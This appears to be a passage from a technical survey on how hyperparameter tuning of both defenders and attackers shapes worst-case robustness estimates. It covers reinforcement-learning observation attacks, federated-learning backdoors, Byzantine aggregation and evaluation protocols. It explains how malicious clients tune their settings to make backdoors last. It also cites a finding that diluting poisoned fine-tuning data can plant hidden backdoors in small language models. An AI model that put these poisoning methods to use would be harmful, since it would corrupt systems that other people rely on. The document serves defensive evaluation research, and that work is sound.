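Tuning takes far more computation in reinforcement learning, where a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. An attacker can slightly alter what the agent observes at each moment, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot. Because one bad action can lead to a fall many steps later, the strongest attackers are neural networks that learn to lower the agent's return. Training them involves a learning rate and other hyperparameters, and a badly trained attacker makes the agent look safe.

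In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested whether the best attacker settings for one defence also work against another. They trained six defences and attacked each with 432 versions of the PA-AD attacker. It learns which action would do the most damage, then uses the agent's gradient to find a small change in the observation that pushes the agent towards that action. The versions covered every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for the network that estimates its future rewards, two activation functions, three strengths of a term that encourages exploration, and two limits on the size of each update.

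For each defence, they took the strongest 5% of the attackers, about 22 configurations, and measured the overlap between these sets by the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two sets of 22 that share 11 members have a similarity of 11/33, or 0.33, while two random sets of this size would average about 0.03. Andam and colleagues found low similarity across the six defences and concluded that evaluators must tune the attacker separately for each. Reusing attacker settings tuned on one defence to attack another is much the same mistake as replaying a stored poisoning attack after the learner has retuned.

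Chance may explain part of the low overlap, since training an attacker twice with the same settings can give different results. Comparing the top 5% for the same defence across random seeds would show how much overlap to expect at best. Andam and colleagues trained every PA-AD configuration with three seeds but did not report this comparison.

The full evaluation also included 600 attackers of a kind called SA-RL, which learn the altered observation directly, and 432 of a kind called Robust SARSA, which estimate the value of the agent's actions. With 1,296 PA-AD attackers, each agent faced 2,328 in total, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work. These are the lowest returns on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot:

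| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

PA-ATLA had the highest return against both SA-RL and PA-AD, but Robust SARSA reduced its return to 1,624. PA-ATLA is trained against attackers of the PA-AD kind, so one of these tests resembles its training. For this reason, the 2019 guidelines warn against relying on the attack used in training. Testing with another kind of attacker was still necessary after one kind had been tuned hundreds of times.

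The ranking of the defences is less certain than the finding about attackers. Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, had the highest worst-case return in all three main environments. However, they chose each defence's final settings based on its results against the attackers used for the reported figures. They searched at least 135 settings for Advis and at most 72 for SA-Reg, which gave Advis more chances of a lucky result.

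### Averaging over the worst attackers

With thousands of attackers, the evaluator also has to decide how to summarise the returns. The mean and median can hide disasters. In one comparison of five agents by Andam and colleagues, both measures ranked first an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers, ahead of one that never did. They recommend either the lowest return or the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst attackers. With $m$ attackers and returns sorted from lowest to highest, it is

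$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)},\qquad k=\alpha m$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of attackers to include. At $\alpha=1$ this is the mean, and when $k=1$ it is the lowest return.

Suppose agent A earns 3,000 against 98 attackers and nothing against the other two, while agent B earns 2,500 against all 100.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,940 | 2,500 |
| Worst 20% | 2,700 | 2,500 |
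| Worst 10% | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| Worst 5% | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Lowest return | 0 | 2,500 |

Agent A looks better if the average covers more than 12 attackers and worse if it covers fewer. The ranking also reversed on Walker2d, where Advis did better than SA-Reg over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer and worse over larger fractions.

The lowest return depends on a single attacker, whose success may be partly due to a lucky training run. CVaR over the worst 1% of 2,328 attackers averages 23 returns, so one unusual result matters less. Andam and colleagues also consider the lowest return too conservative where rare failures are tolerable, but they recommend a small $\alpha$ for safety-critical uses.

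One weakness of CVaR as a measure of the worst case is that it depends on which attackers the evaluator includes. If the evaluator adds 100 attackers too weak to affect agent A, the worst 5% covers ten attackers instead of five, and A's figure rises from 1,800 to 2,400 even though A is no more robust. Adding attackers can never raise the lowest return. CVaR is therefore suitable for comparing agents that face the same attackers, but a security claim also needs the lowest return, since a well-informed attacker will use whatever works best.

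### Is unlimited tuning fair?

More tuning can only bring a single classifier's measured robustness down towards its true value, so evaluators scoring one classifier can keep tuning their attacks. Tuning without a stopping point does make comparisons between defences unfair, because no score is ever final and a defence that attracts many attackers will look worse than one nobody has attacked.

To compare models fairly, the evaluator can give each one the same search budget, meaning the same search method, range of settings and number of trials. The most effective attack settings may then differ between models. Using identical settings for all models is less fair because it favours whichever defence the attack works least well against with those settings.

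Simple arithmetic helps to choose the number of trials. If an evaluator draws $n$ settings at random, the chance that at least one is among the strongest 5% is

$$1-0.95^n$$

which is 94% for $n=56$, however many hyperparameters the attack has. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 Robust SARSA settings against PA-ATLA. As the number grew, the results approached those of their full grid of 144 settings but never beat them. A modest random search can thus come close to a thorough one, though it may miss a rare setting that does much more damage than the rest. Evaluating all six defences with the full set of attackers took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment, or 36 minutes per attacker, so the saving matters.

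A defence that merely slows the attack down will score well if the attack's computational budget is small. Carlini and colleagues point out that few real attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, and they cite a case that needed a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. A stable rate shows that the search has converged, but possibly on a poor solution. For example, an attack with a gradient of zero gives the same result after any number of steps.

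Some warning signs reveal that an attack is stuck. Athalye and colleagues list several, including single-step attacks that beat longer ones and gradient-free attacks that beat attacks with full knowledge of the model. Croce and Hein's results include a clear case, the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, making the gradient useless. FAB changed none of the defended model's correct predictions and the better APGD attack left 32% accuracy, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20%.

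### Planting a weakness to test the attack

A more direct check is to run the attack on a model with a known weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, create such a model by changing only the last layer of the defended network. For each test image, they draw random points well inside the permitted region around it and others on its edge, then train a new last layer to separate the two groups. If the layer separates them perfectly, every sampled edge point is a permitted change that alters the label, so a harmful input exists. The evaluator runs the original attack on this modified network and records how often it finds a harmful input.

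Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, two of which nobody had broken, and required a success rate of at least 95% to pass. Eleven evaluations failed, including those of both unbroken defences. In one of these, the attack found a harmful input for only 4% of the images, because a bug let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a success rate of 100%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

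The other unbroken defence used a detector to reject suspicious inputs, but its published evaluation had attacked only the classifier and ignored the detector. To expose this fault, the test also runs in reverse, where the attack must find an input that the detector rejects. The attack scored 26% on the normal version and 63% on the reversed one. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

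A sound evaluation must pass the test, but flawed evaluations can pass too, and two did. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had set it to move inputs away from the model's predicted label rather than the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot catch this error because the modified network makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

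The evaluator therefore has to tune the difficulty of the test as well. Moving the new layer's boundary closer to the edge points makes the test harder because it leaves fewer harmful inputs to find. On one defence, Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks that had reduced the model's accuracy to 32%, 8% and 0.7%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks began to fail it, while the strongest still succeeded every time. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack under test almost always succeeds. Since nearly any attack will pass if the test is easy enough, the evaluator must then compare the attack's success rate with that of random guessing. If random guessing does nearly as well, passing the test is not evidence that the attack is strong.

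## What happens when the learner and the attacker both tune?

The owner of a model can tune it for robustness by attacking each candidate and keeping the setting that performs best under attack. The best setting may depend on the attack. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that low learning rates protect image classifiers against one common kind of attack and high rates protect them against another. An owner who does not know which kind to expect therefore has to compromise.

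### Two attacks that call for opposite learning rates

Neither attacker in the study can see the model's weights. A transfer attacker trains substitute models, uses their gradients to find harmful changes to images, and hopes that the same changes fool the target. A query attacker sends altered images to the target and uses its answers to improve them. Zimmer and Karame gave the transfer attacker ten substitutes and the query attacker Square Attack with a limit of 500 queries. Both could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. These are some of the results for a single network on CIFAR-10, as percentages of test images classified correctly:

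| Learning rate | No attack | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 |
| 0.0008 | 87 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.002 | 91 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |

An owner who tunes only for accuracy on unaltered images would pick a rate of 0.08 or 0.1, and the transfer attack would then reduce accuracy to 0%. An owner who must choose one rate for both attacks does best with 0.0008, which guarantees 21% accuracy. With a different rate for each attack, the accuracies would be 49% and 29%. The fixed-setting, committed and retuned worst cases are therefore 0%, 21% and 29%, expressed as accuracy instead of error.

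The 29% figure applies to an owner who learns which attack is coming and retrains in time. A public service may face both attacks at once, so 21% is more realistic. Even that may be too high, because the per-example figure for the two attacks could be lower. Drawing the rate at random, 0.0008 with probability 62% and 0.08 otherwise, would raise the guarantee to 24% on average. But a query attacker could probably tell which model was in use from its accuracy on ordinary images.

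The gap between the two orders is not always this large. The same calculation for two of the study's other experiments gives:

| Experiment | Tuned on clean accuracy | One rate for both attacks | Best rate for each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 21 | 29 |
| Seven networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 | 17 | 46 | 48 |
| One network, ImageNet | 11 | 21 | 21 |

On ImageNet, the learning rate of 0.002 and the transfer attack form a saddle point, meaning neither the owner nor the attacker can do better by changing only their own choice. The owner therefore loses nothing by committing to that learning rate in advance, although accuracy without an attack falls from 69% to 56%.

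### Why the learning rate has opposite effects

Zimmer and Karame explain the conflict by the smoothness of the trained model. Training with a low learning rate tends to settle on weights around which the loss curves sharply, and the loss then also curves sharply as the input changes. For a query attacker, this curvature is helpful. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at an image, $c$ the increase in loss needed to cause an error and $\sigma$ the largest curvature, the smallest harmful change $\delta$ satisfies

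$$\lVert\delta\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}-\frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

With $c=1$ and $\lVert g\rVert=4$, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 if there is no curvature and 0.125 if $\sigma=4$.

A transfer attacker needs the gradients of the target and the substitutes to point in similar directions. Zimmer and Karame measured the cosine of the angle between them, using a substitute trained at the default learning rate of 0.1. The median was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates. It approached zero at low rates, so a change that harmed the substitute was largely unrelated to the target's weaknesses.

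This explanation also suggests that an attacker who knew the owner had switched to 0.0002 could respond by training the substitutes at that rate too. The gradients might still differ, since two sharply curved models need not curve in the same way. The study did not test this; its substitutes always use default hyperparameters, whatever the target uses. The 49% is therefore the accuracy under an attack that ignores the owner's tuning, and a better transfer attack could lower the committed figure as well.

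The query results are also noisy. Four of the study's tables include a network trained with the same default settings, and its accuracy under the query attack ranges from 26% to 34%. That 8-point spread is as large as the gap between the two orders on CIFAR-10.

Tuning more hyperparameters greatly reduced the accuracy lost to the compromise. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum, batch size and weight decay (another name for the L2 penalty) for high clean accuracy and a high committed worst case, which is the lower of the two accuracies under attack. One combination had 87% accuracy on unaltered images, 51% under transfer and 30% under queries. Its worst case is better than the 29% from choosing the best learning rate for each attack, because the search covered more settings. Separate tuning would also do better over the same larger range, since changing only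 the batch size gave accuracy as high as 36% against queries.

### Honest clients with untuned settings

In federated training, the learner and the attacker can both tune during the same training run. Honest clients use the hyperparameters the server announces, but malicious clients train on their own machines and can use any settings. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) examined how researchers had chosen both sets of hyperparameters when testing backdoor attacks.

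A review of 182 conference papers from 2019 to 2024 found 15 that proposed backdoor attacks on federated classifiers and had public code. Nearly all 15 used a momentum of 0.9 and two local epochs (passes over a client's own data) per round for honest clients. Malicious clients used anywhere from 1 to 15 local epochs. Honest learning rates and batch sizes varied between papers with no apparent consensus. The published attacks had therefore often been tested against learners that nobody had tuned for robustness.

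One learning-rate schedule particularly favoured the attacker. In the published test of A3FL, an attack that adjusts its trigger to anticipate how the shared model will change, the honest clients' learning rate drops to 0.002 when the attack begins. This makes honest updates small just when they are most needed to counteract malicious ones. When Lachnit and Karame kept the honest rate at 0.02 throughout, backdoor accuracy after the attack (the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label) was about 42% lower. The backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which this share stays above half, was up to 79% shorter.

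The constant rate also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 9.7%, so it was not a well-tuned alternative. The original schedule could occur in practice, since engineers often lower the learning rate late in training and an attacker could wait for that phase. But an attacker cannot choose when the server lowers its rate, so a test that ties the attack to the rate drop measures it under conditions the attacker may never get.

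### An attacker who retunes in reply

To see how the two learning rates interact, suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious and uses a learning rate $\beta$ times the honest rate $\eta$. If every client takes one gradient step and the server averages the results, the shared weights change by

$$-\eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,\nabla F_b+\alpha\beta\,\nabla F_m\big]$$

where $F_b$ is the honest clients' loss and $F_m$ the attacker's. If the two gradients have equal length and opposite directions, the attacker prevails when $\alpha\beta>1-\alpha$. With 10% malicious clients this means $\beta>9$, so at an honest rate of 0.05 the attacker needs a rate above 0.45, and at 0.5 a rate above 4.5.

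By this calculation alone, raising the honest rate would achieve nothing, because the attacker could raise the malicious rate in proportion. Lachnit and Karame argue that the attacker is still limited, because high honest rates have a regularising effect that makes a backdoor harder to plant, and very high malicious rates can make training diverge. They tested a range of malicious rates for each honest rate and compared the highest backdoor accuracies. Raising the honest rate from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced this maximum by 4 points for A3FL and by 32 to 52 points for three other attacks. Smaller batches and more local epochs had similar effects.

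They then looked for one honest configuration to use against every attack. They searched 24 combinations, assuming a "greedy" attacker who picks the best malicious value of each hyperparameter separately. The recommended configuration has a learning rate of 0.15 that decays slowly, ten local epochs and batches of 32. They then tested it against a stronger attacker who responds to it by tuning all the malicious hyperparameters jointly.

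The table compares these results with those for the original attack papers' settings. The server has no special defence, and the attacker cares only about the backdoor. Each cell gives the original result, then the new one.

| Attack | Backdoor accuracy during attack (%) | Ordinary accuracy during attack (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6 → 85.3 | 86.9 → 79.8 | 1,000 → 3 |
| Chameleon | 72.3 → 12.3 | 88.9 → 84.7 | 312 → 0 |
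| DarkFed | 22.4 → 16.7 | 84.2 → 84.3 | 0 → 0 |
| FCBA | 52.6 → 3.4 | 63.3 → 11.6 | 237 → 0 |

The study's main result concerns a more cautious A3FL attacker, who tries to avoid detection by keeping the loss of ordinary accuracy within five points. Against this attacker, the backdoor's lifespan fell from 1,000 rounds to 14 (98.6%), with a loss of 2.9 points of ordinary accuracy. The experiment stopped 1,000 rounds after the attack, so the original backdoor may have lasted longer.

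The protection is much weaker while the attack is under way. The cautious attacker still reached a backdoor accuracy of about 75%, and the attacker in the table reached 85%. Tuning therefore helps an organisation that can continue training with honest clients before releasing the model, but it helps much less if people use the shared model while malicious clients still take part, as they might with a phone keyboard that keeps learning.

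Backdoor accuracy under FCBA fell by 49 points because training collapsed, leaving a model little better than guessing among ten classes. This is not a success for the learner, but it raises the average reduction that Lachnit and Karame report across the four attacks to 31.3 points, from 25.3 without FCBA. An attacker who wanted to sabotage the model would prefer the collapsed one, so a configuration chosen to minimise backdoor accuracy may leave the learner open to sabotage.

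The choice of attacker in the search also matters. Lachnit and Karame used the greedy attacker because it needs little computation and usually comes close to the joint search. But when the server used Bulyan, a defence that discards unusual updates and averages values near the median, the greedy A3FL attacker reached only 29.6% backdoor accuracy, while the joint search reached 86.6%. A learner that relied on the greedy figure would have overstated its robustness by 57 percentage points.

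Some defences also looked stronger in earlier tests than they were, because the attacker had not tuned. Krum, for example, keeps only the client update closest to its neighbours. With the original settings, the A3FL attack achieved 15.7% backdoor accuracy against it. After both sides had tuned, this rose to 57.4%, even though the new honest configuration was meant to resist backdoors.

Randomising the settings is unlikely to help here. The server has to announce its choice to all clients, including malicious ones, so the attacker learns the result of any draw. Lachnit and Karame also let each client draw its own hyperparameters. In four of six tests, the model failed to train properly, with an average accuracy of at most 25%.

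### Rehearsing an attack before it comes

An owner who trains a model centrally can prepare for an attack by poisoning the training data and measuring the damage. *Mithridates* (Bagdasarian and Shmatikov, 2024) presents an audit that does this. According to Lachnit and Karame, it estimates how much of the data a simple attacker would have to poison to succeed, and helps the owner find hyperparameters that raise this amount.

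Lachnit and Karame object that the attacker in the audit does not adapt and uses the same training hyperparameters as everyone else. The objection is decisive for federated training, where malicious clients run their own training. It is weaker when the attacker only supplies data, because the owner does all the training and the attacker has no learning rate to choose. But even this attacker can redesign the poison after learning the owner's hyperparameters, so the best attacker needs at most as much data as the non-adaptive attacker in the audit.

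Such a limit may cause the audit to rank settings wrongly. Suppose the simple attacker has to poison 1% of the data under setting A and 3% under setting B, so B looks more robust. If a better attack needs 0.5% under A and 0.2% under B, the owner should have chosen A.

Lukas and Kerschbaum similarly consider a defender who tunes a defence by poisoning its own model. Whether this helps depends on which attacks the defender tests. In the earlier spam table, a provider that tests only attack 2 picks the weak penalty, and its error can reach 40%. If it tests both attacks, it picks the strong penalty, which limits the error to 30%.

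A rehearsal also has to use the same data mixture the learner will train on. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) reports that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added. An owner who tested a suspicious data set by itself might find it harmless, then create the backdoor by adding clean examples as a precaution. The search should therefore include the proportion of clean data, and the owner cannot assume that more clean data is always safer.

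### A worst case that chooses when to stop

Researchers who compare defences for federated training often run several attacks and report the lowest accuracy. How they calculate this figure determines which worst case they measure. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for such comparisons. The library tests ways of combining client updates when some clients are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything. For each attack, it records the highest test accuracy the model reaches during training. It then reports the lowest of these maxima.

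Write $A(t,a)$ for the accuracy after $t$ rounds under attack $a$. The reported figure is

$$\min_a\max_t A(t,a)$$

The number of rounds is a hyperparameter, as it is in early stopping. This formula picks the best value separately for each attack, using the test set, so it gives the retuned worst case for the stopping point. A server that has to fix the number of rounds in advance can guarantee only

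$$\max_t\min_a A(t,a)$$

These invented accuracies show how far apart the two can be:

| Rounds | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85 | 60 | 60 |
| 400 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| 600 | 40 | 88 | 40 |

The maximum accuracies are 85% and 88%, so the metric is 85%. But the best fixed stopping point, 400 rounds, guarantees only 70%, and a server that always trains for 600 rounds can guarantee no more than 40%. An evaluator can compute the 70% figure from the same training runs by taking the lowest accuracy across attacks at each round, then choosing the round where it is highest.

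The library's figure would be right for a server with enough trusted validation data to recognise the best model during each attack. Many servers in federated training have no such data because clients keep their data private. Even a server with trusted data would sometimes pick the wrong round, while the metric always uses the best one.

Random variation raises the reported figure further. The sample configuration from González and colleagues trains for 800 steps and measures accuracy every 50, which gives 16 measurements after training starts. If accuracy actually stayed constant and each measurement varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the 16 would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.8 points on average.

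A sample run in the ByzFL documentation, with one malicious client and three honest ones, shows that accuracy can fluctuate during training. Accuracy reached 93.2% after 300 steps, fell to 85.9% after 400, peaked at 97.8% after 900, and ended at 97.3% after 1,000. Because the metric uses peak accuracy, it would overstate the final accuracy by half a point here, and by more than seven points if training had stopped after 400 steps.

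### Which other settings the metric holds constant

The stopping point is the only setting that the metric itself optimises. In the sample configuration, the honest clients' momentum, weight decay and batch size each have one value for all the attacks, and so does the learning rate, which starts at 0.1 and halves at steps 200 and 400. With $h_0$ for these constant settings, the result is

$$\min_a\max_t A(h_0,t,a)$$

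This combines a retuned figure with a fixed-setting figure. The first is too optimistic for a server that has to commit to one setting, and the second is too pessimistic for a server that can retune well. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The attacker can also tune. Two of the library's attacks multiply a malicious direction by an adjustable factor. In their optimised versions, the attacker tries a range of factors at every step and keeps the one that moves the combined update furthest from the honest average. The chosen factor therefore depends on how the server currently combines updates. However, the largest disturbance at one step may not do the most harm by the end of training, so even the optimised attack may miss the worst case.

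An earlier release of ByzFL, *Framework for Byzantine ML*, lets users list several values for each hyperparameter. A script then picks the best ones and charts the results. The documentation doesn't specify whether the script picks them separately for each attack, which would make the results retuned figures for every hyperparameter, or once for all attacks, which would make them partly committed.

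Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, used the same metric with five attacks to study one hyperparameter, the clipping threshold. Clipping shortens any client's gradient that is longer than a threshold $C$. The researchers computed the metric separately for thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20, so the best of the four results is

$$\max_C\min_a\max_t A(C,t,a)$$

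The threshold is committed, because it has to serve all five attacks, while the stopping point is retuned.

No threshold worked well in every setting. In tests on handwritten digits with 15 clients whose data differed strongly, $C=2$ was best against three malicious clients, but accuracy fell below 50% against four. When the clients' data differed even more, $C=20$ was much better. $C=2$ worked well when malicious clients reversed their gradients but failed when they trained on false labels.

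Allouah and colleagues therefore replace the constant with a rule that sets $C$ from the gradients the server receives. If $f$ of the $n$ clients may be malicious, the rule shortens the

$$k=\Big\lfloor\frac{2f(n-f)}{n}\Big\rfloor$$

longest gradients to the length of the next longest. With 15 clients and $f=3$, it shortens the four longest to the length of the fifth. In the digit experiments, this matched or beat the best constant threshold in every configuration.

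The attacker can influence the data that the rule tunes on, but only to a limited extent. Since $k$ is at least $f$, the $k+1$ longest gradients always include at least one from an honest client. The threshold therefore never exceeds the length of the longest honest gradient, however long the malicious ones are.

Allouah and colleagues prove that a server using the rule keeps its robustness guarantee, with an error bound at most three times as large. A constant threshold has no such guarantee. If all the honest clients sent the same gradient of length 10 and $C$ were 2, the combined gradient would have length at most 2, even though the honest clients agreed perfectly. Because the proof covers the tuning rule, a rule that responds to untrusted data is provably safer here than a setting chosen in advance.

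### Guessing the number of malicious clients

The clipping rule still needs a value for $f$, as do many other defences. The server rarely knows the true value, so it has to assume one. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the harm a wrong guess does.

The trimmed mean, a common defence, shows both kinds of error. For each parameter of the model, it drops the $\hat f$ highest and $\hat f$ lowest client values and averages the rest, where $\hat f$ is the assumed number of malicious clients. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and two malicious clients each send 1,000. With $\hat f=2$, the result is 4, close to the honest average of 3. With $\hat f=1$, one of the malicious values remains and the result is 202.8. The attacker could make this result arbitrarily large by sending larger numbers.

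Guessing too high can cause error even if nobody attacks. Suppose seven honest clients send five zeros and two sevens, perhaps because two hospitals treat unusual patients. The true average is 2, but with $\hat f=2$ the trimmed mean drops both sevens and returns 0. The server cannot distinguish an honest minority from an attack of the same size.

Chen and colleagues prove that every defence designed for $\hat f$ malicious clients has this problem. If the true number is $f\le\hat f$, the worst squared error, relative to the variance among the honest values, is at least

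$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

In the hospital example, the squared error is 4 and the variance is 10, so their ratio is 0.4, or $2/(7-0-2)$. One combination of existing defences has been proven to stay within a factor of 84 of this lower limit. Limits of the same form apply to the error of the trained model. If $\hat f$ is too low, training can diverge for any constant learning rate.

With 100 clients, the formula gives these values:

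| Assumed number | None malicious | 10 malicious | 20 malicious | 40 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | no limit | no limit |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 | no limit |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

If the attacker may control up to 40 clients, the bottom-right entry is a saddle point. By this formula, the committed and retuned worst cases are both 2.00, so learning the true number of malicious clients would not improve the server's worst case. It would help a lot against smaller attacks. For example, if no clients are malicious, a server that knows this can use the plain average and avoid the error, while one that assumes 40 has a relative error of at least 0.67.

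The early ByzFL release has separate settings for the assumed and the true number of malicious clients, and an option to keep only the runs in which they match. Using that option gives the server information it would not normally have. The results then overstate how robust the server would be if its assumed number were too low, and omit the accuracy it would lose if that number were too high.

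## What evaluation protocol gives a worst case that can be trusted?

A worst-case figure is trustworthy if other researchers can see which settings, attacks and order of moves it covers, and can recompute it for a different order. An evaluator can achieve this in six steps.

1. State who chooses last and what each side sees. One sentence is enough, for instance that the spammer knows the tuning rule and poisons the training mail, and the provider then retunes on trusted mail. It determines which worst case the evaluation should report.
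2. List the hyperparameters, search space and budget of both sides, including the settings that nobody tuned. For the attacker, these include the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.
3. Use separate data for tuning, for early stopping and for the final test.
4. Rerun the whole tuning rule under each attack. If the real learner retunes five hyperparameters, retuning only one of them measures a different learner.
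5. Reoptimise the attack after any change to the learner. When Croce and Hein compared versions of PGD, the best version varied from one classifier to the next, so an attack tuned on last month's model may be weak against this month's.
6. Publish the full table of settings by attacks, with a column for no attack.

### Three sets of held-out data

Early stopping needs its own data because it picks the best of many epochs for every candidate setting. If the same examples then rank the candidates, a setting whose accuracy fluctuates a lot between epochs has an unfair advantage. The final test needs data that played no part in either choice. For example, in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned on 12,000 validation images and kept 10,000 handwritten digits and 26,000 photographed house numbers for testing.

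Many researchers nevertheless tune on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, with 30 random settings per search. Choosing the setting on the test set inflated accuracy on all five tasks, but only mildly compared with other sources of variation, such as how the data were split. The ranking of the models barely changed as long as every model had the same advantage. These experiments had no attacker, but if the result carries over to evaluations with one, test-set tuning does less harm to a comparison between defences than to a claim that the error never exceeds 25%.

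The result also depends on which data the attacker tunes on. An attacker who alters test inputs can tune on those same inputs, since every harmful change is a real failure of the model. But poison optimised on the final test set may overstate the damage to new data, so the evaluator should optimise it on other examples.

### What the table has to contain

Each column must hold one attack that stays the same in every row, which for poisoning means one poisoned data set. Suppose attacks 1 and 2 in the invented spam table are both label-flipping attacks, and an evaluator merges them into one column that keeps the worse figure for each setting. The merged column reads 40%, 30% and 45%, so its lowest entry is 30%. With separate columns, readers can see that a provider that retunes well has an error of at most 25%.

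Each cell needs both the validation error available to the tuning rule and the error on clean test data. Readers can then work out the pipeline worst case for any rule that selects by validation error. They find the setting with the lowest validation error in each column, then take the highest test error among those settings. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) used a stored table in a similar way in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*. They measured 19,208 configurations in advance, compared search programs by looking up results instead of training new models, and made the table public.

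Random variation makes the worst entry look worse than it is. Suppose the evaluator averages three runs per cell, the runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and 60 attacks all do equal damage. The highest of the 60 averages will then exceed the true error by about 1.3 points. Rerunning the worst attack with fresh random seeds and reporting the new figure removes this bias.

### The cost of a full table

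Take a study with 20 settings, 6 attacks, 10 configurations of each attack and 3 random seeds. Poisoning changes the training data, so every combination needs its own training run:

$$20\times6\times10\times3=3{,}600$$

A test-time attack leaves training unchanged, so the evaluator trains $20\times3=60$ models and attacks each in 60 ways, for a total of 3,600 attack runs. The no-attack column adds 60 training runs to the poisoning study and none to the test-time study.

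The configurations measured by Mendes and colleagues took about 50,000 GPU-hours in total, or 2.6 each. At that rate, 3,600 training runs would take seven weeks on eight GPUs. The smaller models of Fregonara and colleagues averaged 13 minutes each, and at that rate the same runs would take about four days.

This count excludes the training runs needed to create the poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues needed 600 runs to optimise one poisoned data set against their largest network. At that rate, building 60 data sets would take 36,000 runs, ten times as many as filling the table. Building them separately against each of the 20 settings would take 720,000 runs, and testing all 1,200 resulting data sets under every setting would take another 72,000.

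Adding hyperparameters also multiplies the computation needed. Mendes and colleagues studied ordinary training followed by adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attack has altered. Allowing the two phases to have different learning rates, momentums and batch sizes raised the number of configurations from 320 to 2,560. The best separate settings reduced the error under attack by an average of only 5% relative to the best shared settings, although the reduction was about 30% for one combination of model and conditions.

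### Savings that leave the answer unchanged

An evaluator who wants only the committed worst case can drop a setting once any attack raises its error above another setting's worst case. In the spam table, error under the strong penalty never exceeds 30%. Attack 1 causes 40% error under the weak penalty and 45% under the third setting, so neither needs testing against attack 2. For the retuned worst case, the evaluator can drop attacks instead. Attack 2 causes at least 25% error under every setting, while attack 1 causes only 18% under the strong penalty, so attack 1 cannot be the worst. Either shortcut leaves gaps in the table, so readers can no longer compute the other orders.

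Similar reasoning limits how many attacks the evaluator needs to build. The evaluator starts with one attack, finds the best setting against it, builds a new attack against that setting, and adds the new attack to the table. With attack 1 alone, the strong penalty looks safe at 18%. Attacking it directly produces attack 2, which causes 30%. The strong penalty is still the best choice against both attacks, and no other attack on the list does more damage to it, so the search can stop. With real attacks, the decision to stop is only as reliable as the search for new attacks.

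Individual attack runs can also be shorter. If PGD takes steps of constant size and returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same cycle forever. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, 2025) stop the attack when they detect such a cycle. This gives exactly the same robustness estimate as the full run, with much less computation when the full run would take thousands of steps.

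### Cheap substitutes and their biases

Other methods reduce computation by replacing the quantity of interest with something easier to measure. Adversarial training is slow because it attacks every batch of training data, often with many gradient steps. Mendes and colleagues tested whether training with ten steps, five steps or the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could identify good settings for training with 20 steps.

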